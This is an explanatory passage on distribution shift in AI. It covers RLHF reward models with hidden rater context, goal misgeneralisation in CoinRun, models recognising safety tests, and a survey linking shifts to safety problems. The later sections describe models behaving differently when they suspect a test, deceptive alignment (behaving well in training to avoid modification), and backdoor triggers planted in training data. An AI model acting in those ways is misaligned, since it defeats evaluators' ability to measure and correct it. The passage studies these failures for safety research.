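Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found a milder version in four small open models, using 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as heads of government and football coaches. In 4% to 10% of the changes that a model could be shown to have learned, it rated the old holder as more likely than the new one, even though it could produce the new one. Adding a date corrected 61% to 81% of these cases.

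### Preferences from unrecorded raters

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater picks the better of two answers, a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In this setting, X is the pair of answers and Y is the rater's choice. The reward model usually does not receive the rater's identity or aims. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context.

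The standard reward model gives each answer a single score u and assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data contain unlimited comparisons of every pair, equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another one. To see why, set the derivative of the training loss with respect to u(a) to zero:

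Σ_b e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)) = Σ_b p(a,b),

where p(a,b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. The fitted model must therefore give every answer the same average win rate as it has in the data. Under the model's formula, an answer with a higher score always has a higher average win rate, so ranking by score and ranking by Borda count give the same order.

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a mild fever, and raters compare a short answer, a full answer and a refusal that tells the user to see a doctor. Lay raters rank the short answer first, the full answer second and the refusal last. Clinicians rank the full answer first, the refusal second and the short answer last. The table gives each answer's average win rate for two mixes of raters.

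| Answer | 80% lay raters | 60% lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 60% |
| Full | 60% | 70% |
| Refusal | 10% | 20% |

When the share of lay raters falls from 80% to 60%, the full answer overtakes the short one, although 60% of raters still prefer the short answer to either alternative. The full answer wins because every rater prefers it to the refusal. This concept shift comes entirely from the change in the mix of raters, since no individual rater's preferences have changed.

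The ranking also depends on which pairs the raters see. If the developers drop the refusal, the short answer beats the full one by 60% to 40%. A single score per answer cannot reproduce all these choices, so the best fit depends on P(X), as it does for any model that is too simple. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the lay raters pretended to prefer the refusal to the full answer, their preferred short answer would rank first, with a win rate of 60%, against 50% for the refusal and 40% for the full answer.

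A reward model that received the type of rater as an input would face only a covariate shift. But someone would still have to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow. The lender didn't have to make that kind of choice, because whether a loan defaults is a matter of fact.

Comparisons between answers may not show which one benefits people most on average, though that is a natural criterion for choosing. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students on low incomes. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about it and the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant then gives an average benefit of 1.2 units. If the 20% gained only one unit, there would be an average loss of 0.6. The comparisons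 are identical in both cases because 80% of users still prefer not to see the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, however many there are. The ranking is still correct if the hidden context only adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer.

Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, with no label to show the reward model which criterion applied. On pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32% of the time when it used average scores, but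 13% when it used the bottom of each answer's range, with a loss of two points in accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement therefore came from marking down answers on which the two halves of the data disagreed.

They also measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. This version gave 0.63 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.41 for both together. The other version gave 0.53 for the combined data. The drop to 0.41 is a useful sign of hidden context, but a developer with only the combined data would have no baseline to compare it with.

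### An agent that ran past the coin

Some failures look like concept shift even though the input contains everything the model needs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored it. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

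Let X be the state of the game and the agent's move, and let Y be the reward. Both in training and afterwards, the rules give 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for reaching the end without it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an earlier paper that proposed the game, describes the reward as a fixed constant. The reward for a given state and move therefore stayed the same, and only the mix of states changed. The new states, such as one with a coin in the middle of the level, had never occurred in training, so this is covariate shift without support overlap. The training data do not determine the reward in these states, but the game's unchanged reward code does.

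In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, so more training on the same levels could not have distinguished them. For someone who records only whether the agent reached the end, the relationship between reaching it and reward does change, because doing so always earned 10 points in training and often earns nothing afterwards. But the agent sees the screen, so the relationship between what it sees and reward can change only when the coin is off the screen. The coin's position is then a hidden variable, and the best move given what the agent can see may depend on where coins usually lie. That does not explain why an agent would run past a coin in plain view.

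The classification points to a remedy. If the reward had changed, the developers would need rewards from the new game. It had not, so they need only more varied levels under the old rules. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level and found that the agent then coped with coins anywhere, so full support overlap was evidently unnecessary there. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on the goal's position until that position varied over quite a large region.

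*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the new levels, against 55.5% for a baseline, so even its successes may have been mostly accidental. A second agent also practised on the new levels, without receiving any rewards there, and learned to go for the coin. The unrewarded levels could show that the coin and the right-hand end were different things, but not which one earned points, because a game that rewarded reaching the end would have produced the same data. The agent's preference for the coin must therefore have come from the method's own assumptions.

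In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the developers wanted, which the agent could not have learned from the training rewards.

### Safety tests as predictions

A safety test measures how often a model does something under recorded conditions, such as helping with a given type of dangerous request. To predict the model's behaviour in use, a developer can reweight the results to match the mix of requests that real users send. As with the lender, this works only if the model behaves the same way in testing and in use when the recorded conditions are the same.

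Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, could break that assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the tests and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests, it misbehaves in 1.8% of tests and 4.6% of real cases.

This is a concept shift for an evaluator who records only the type of request. But a model computes its output from its entire input, apart from some random sampling. If X includes every word of the input, P(Y|X) is the same in testing and in use as long as the developer does not change the model. The problem is then support overlap, because the tests may include nothing similar enough to real use. Making some of the tests from real conversations might solve that, but recording more about the existing tests will not.

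*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use when asked. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model from each of the three main companies did best. The identity of the transcript's writer was a hidden variable in this measurement, and it accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real-use transcripts. All the models judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use. Mixing writers could change the ranking of the models, so Li and colleagues added a partial correction.

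Models do not always mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results published by Anthropic. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

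None of these figures shows that behaviour changes. If the imaginary model misbehaved equally often whether or not it recognised a test, its awareness would make no difference to the prediction. The evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. Other researchers have strengthened or weakened a model's internal signs of test awareness and found that its behaviour did change, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said that it was being tested. That decision was defensible without evidence of how the model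 behaved when it did not suspect a test, but frequent remarks of this kind do not by themselves make the results wrong.

Test conditions can also go unrecorded because software sets them without the tester's knowledge. *Dating the Model* (2026) studied dates that software inserts into system prompts, using questions whose answers do not depend on the date. Phan and Nguyen report that changing only the date moved scores by up to 14 points. When they reached GPT-5.5 through a reseller, the model had access to the date in all seven of their checks, although they had not supplied it. Two evaluators could therefore send the same questions to the same model and get different results without knowing why.

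### A published mapping from shifts to safety problems

In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) match causes of distribution shift to safety problems by comparing their formal definitions.

| Cause of shift | What changes | Matched problem |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection bias | P(X), with P(Y\|X) fixed | Training on less data, so that more people can study AI |
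| Group selection bias | The sizes of groups, with P(Y\|X) fixed | Unequal error rates between groups |
| Environmental change | The relationship of some features to Y, while others stay stable | Unfairness, uninterpretable features, misaligned goals and backdoor attacks |
| Content change | Also the correlations between features | Uninterpretable features |
| Generalised label shift | P(Y), with some feature stable given Y | Unequal error rates given the true outcome |
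| Open-set label shift | New classes appear | Overconfidence about unfamiliar inputs |

The most exact matches are with fairness. If the environment is a protected attribute such as sex, a score that has the same relationship to the outcome in every environment meets a standard definition of fairness. A method that achieves this invariance therefore also achieves that form of fairness, and vice versa.

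The survey classes goal misgeneralisation under environmental change, which it treats as a form of group selection bias with P(Y|X) fixed. This agrees with the classification of CoinRun above, in which the coin is the stable feature and the right-hand end is the unstable one. The survey concludes that methods for ignoring unstable features could also help to give agents the intended goal. This is plausible when the training levels differ enough to show which feature is unstable. The original CoinRun levels did not, so those methods could not have identified the unstable feature.

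The survey extends the argument to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid modification and then stops. The argument fits this case much more loosely, because methods for environmental change look for predictors that do well in every training environment, and a deceptive model would do well in all of them.

The survey has no separate category for concept shift caused by a hidden variable. Environmental change requires some feature of the input to have a stable relationship to the outcome. An undated question about a Vietnamese village has no such feature, and neither does a pair of answers when the mix of raters changes. A developer who relied on the mapping might therefore look for a better way to train on the existing inputs when they needed to record the date or the rater instead.

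Backdoor attacks show why the missing category matters. In these attacks, someone plants a trigger in the training data that later makes the model give a chosen answer. For example, an attacker might add a small sticker to pictures of stop signs and relabel them as speed limits. The same picture then has one label in the poisoned data and another in reality, which is a concept shift. If the attacker instead adds the sticker only to pictures of real speed limits, every label is correct. The model may still learn that the sticker means "speed limit", because it has never seen a stop sign with one, as in the CoinRun problem. The survey puts both kinds of attack under the same heading. Adding correctly labelled pictures of stop signs with stickers would help against either attack, but checking the existing labels would expose only the first.
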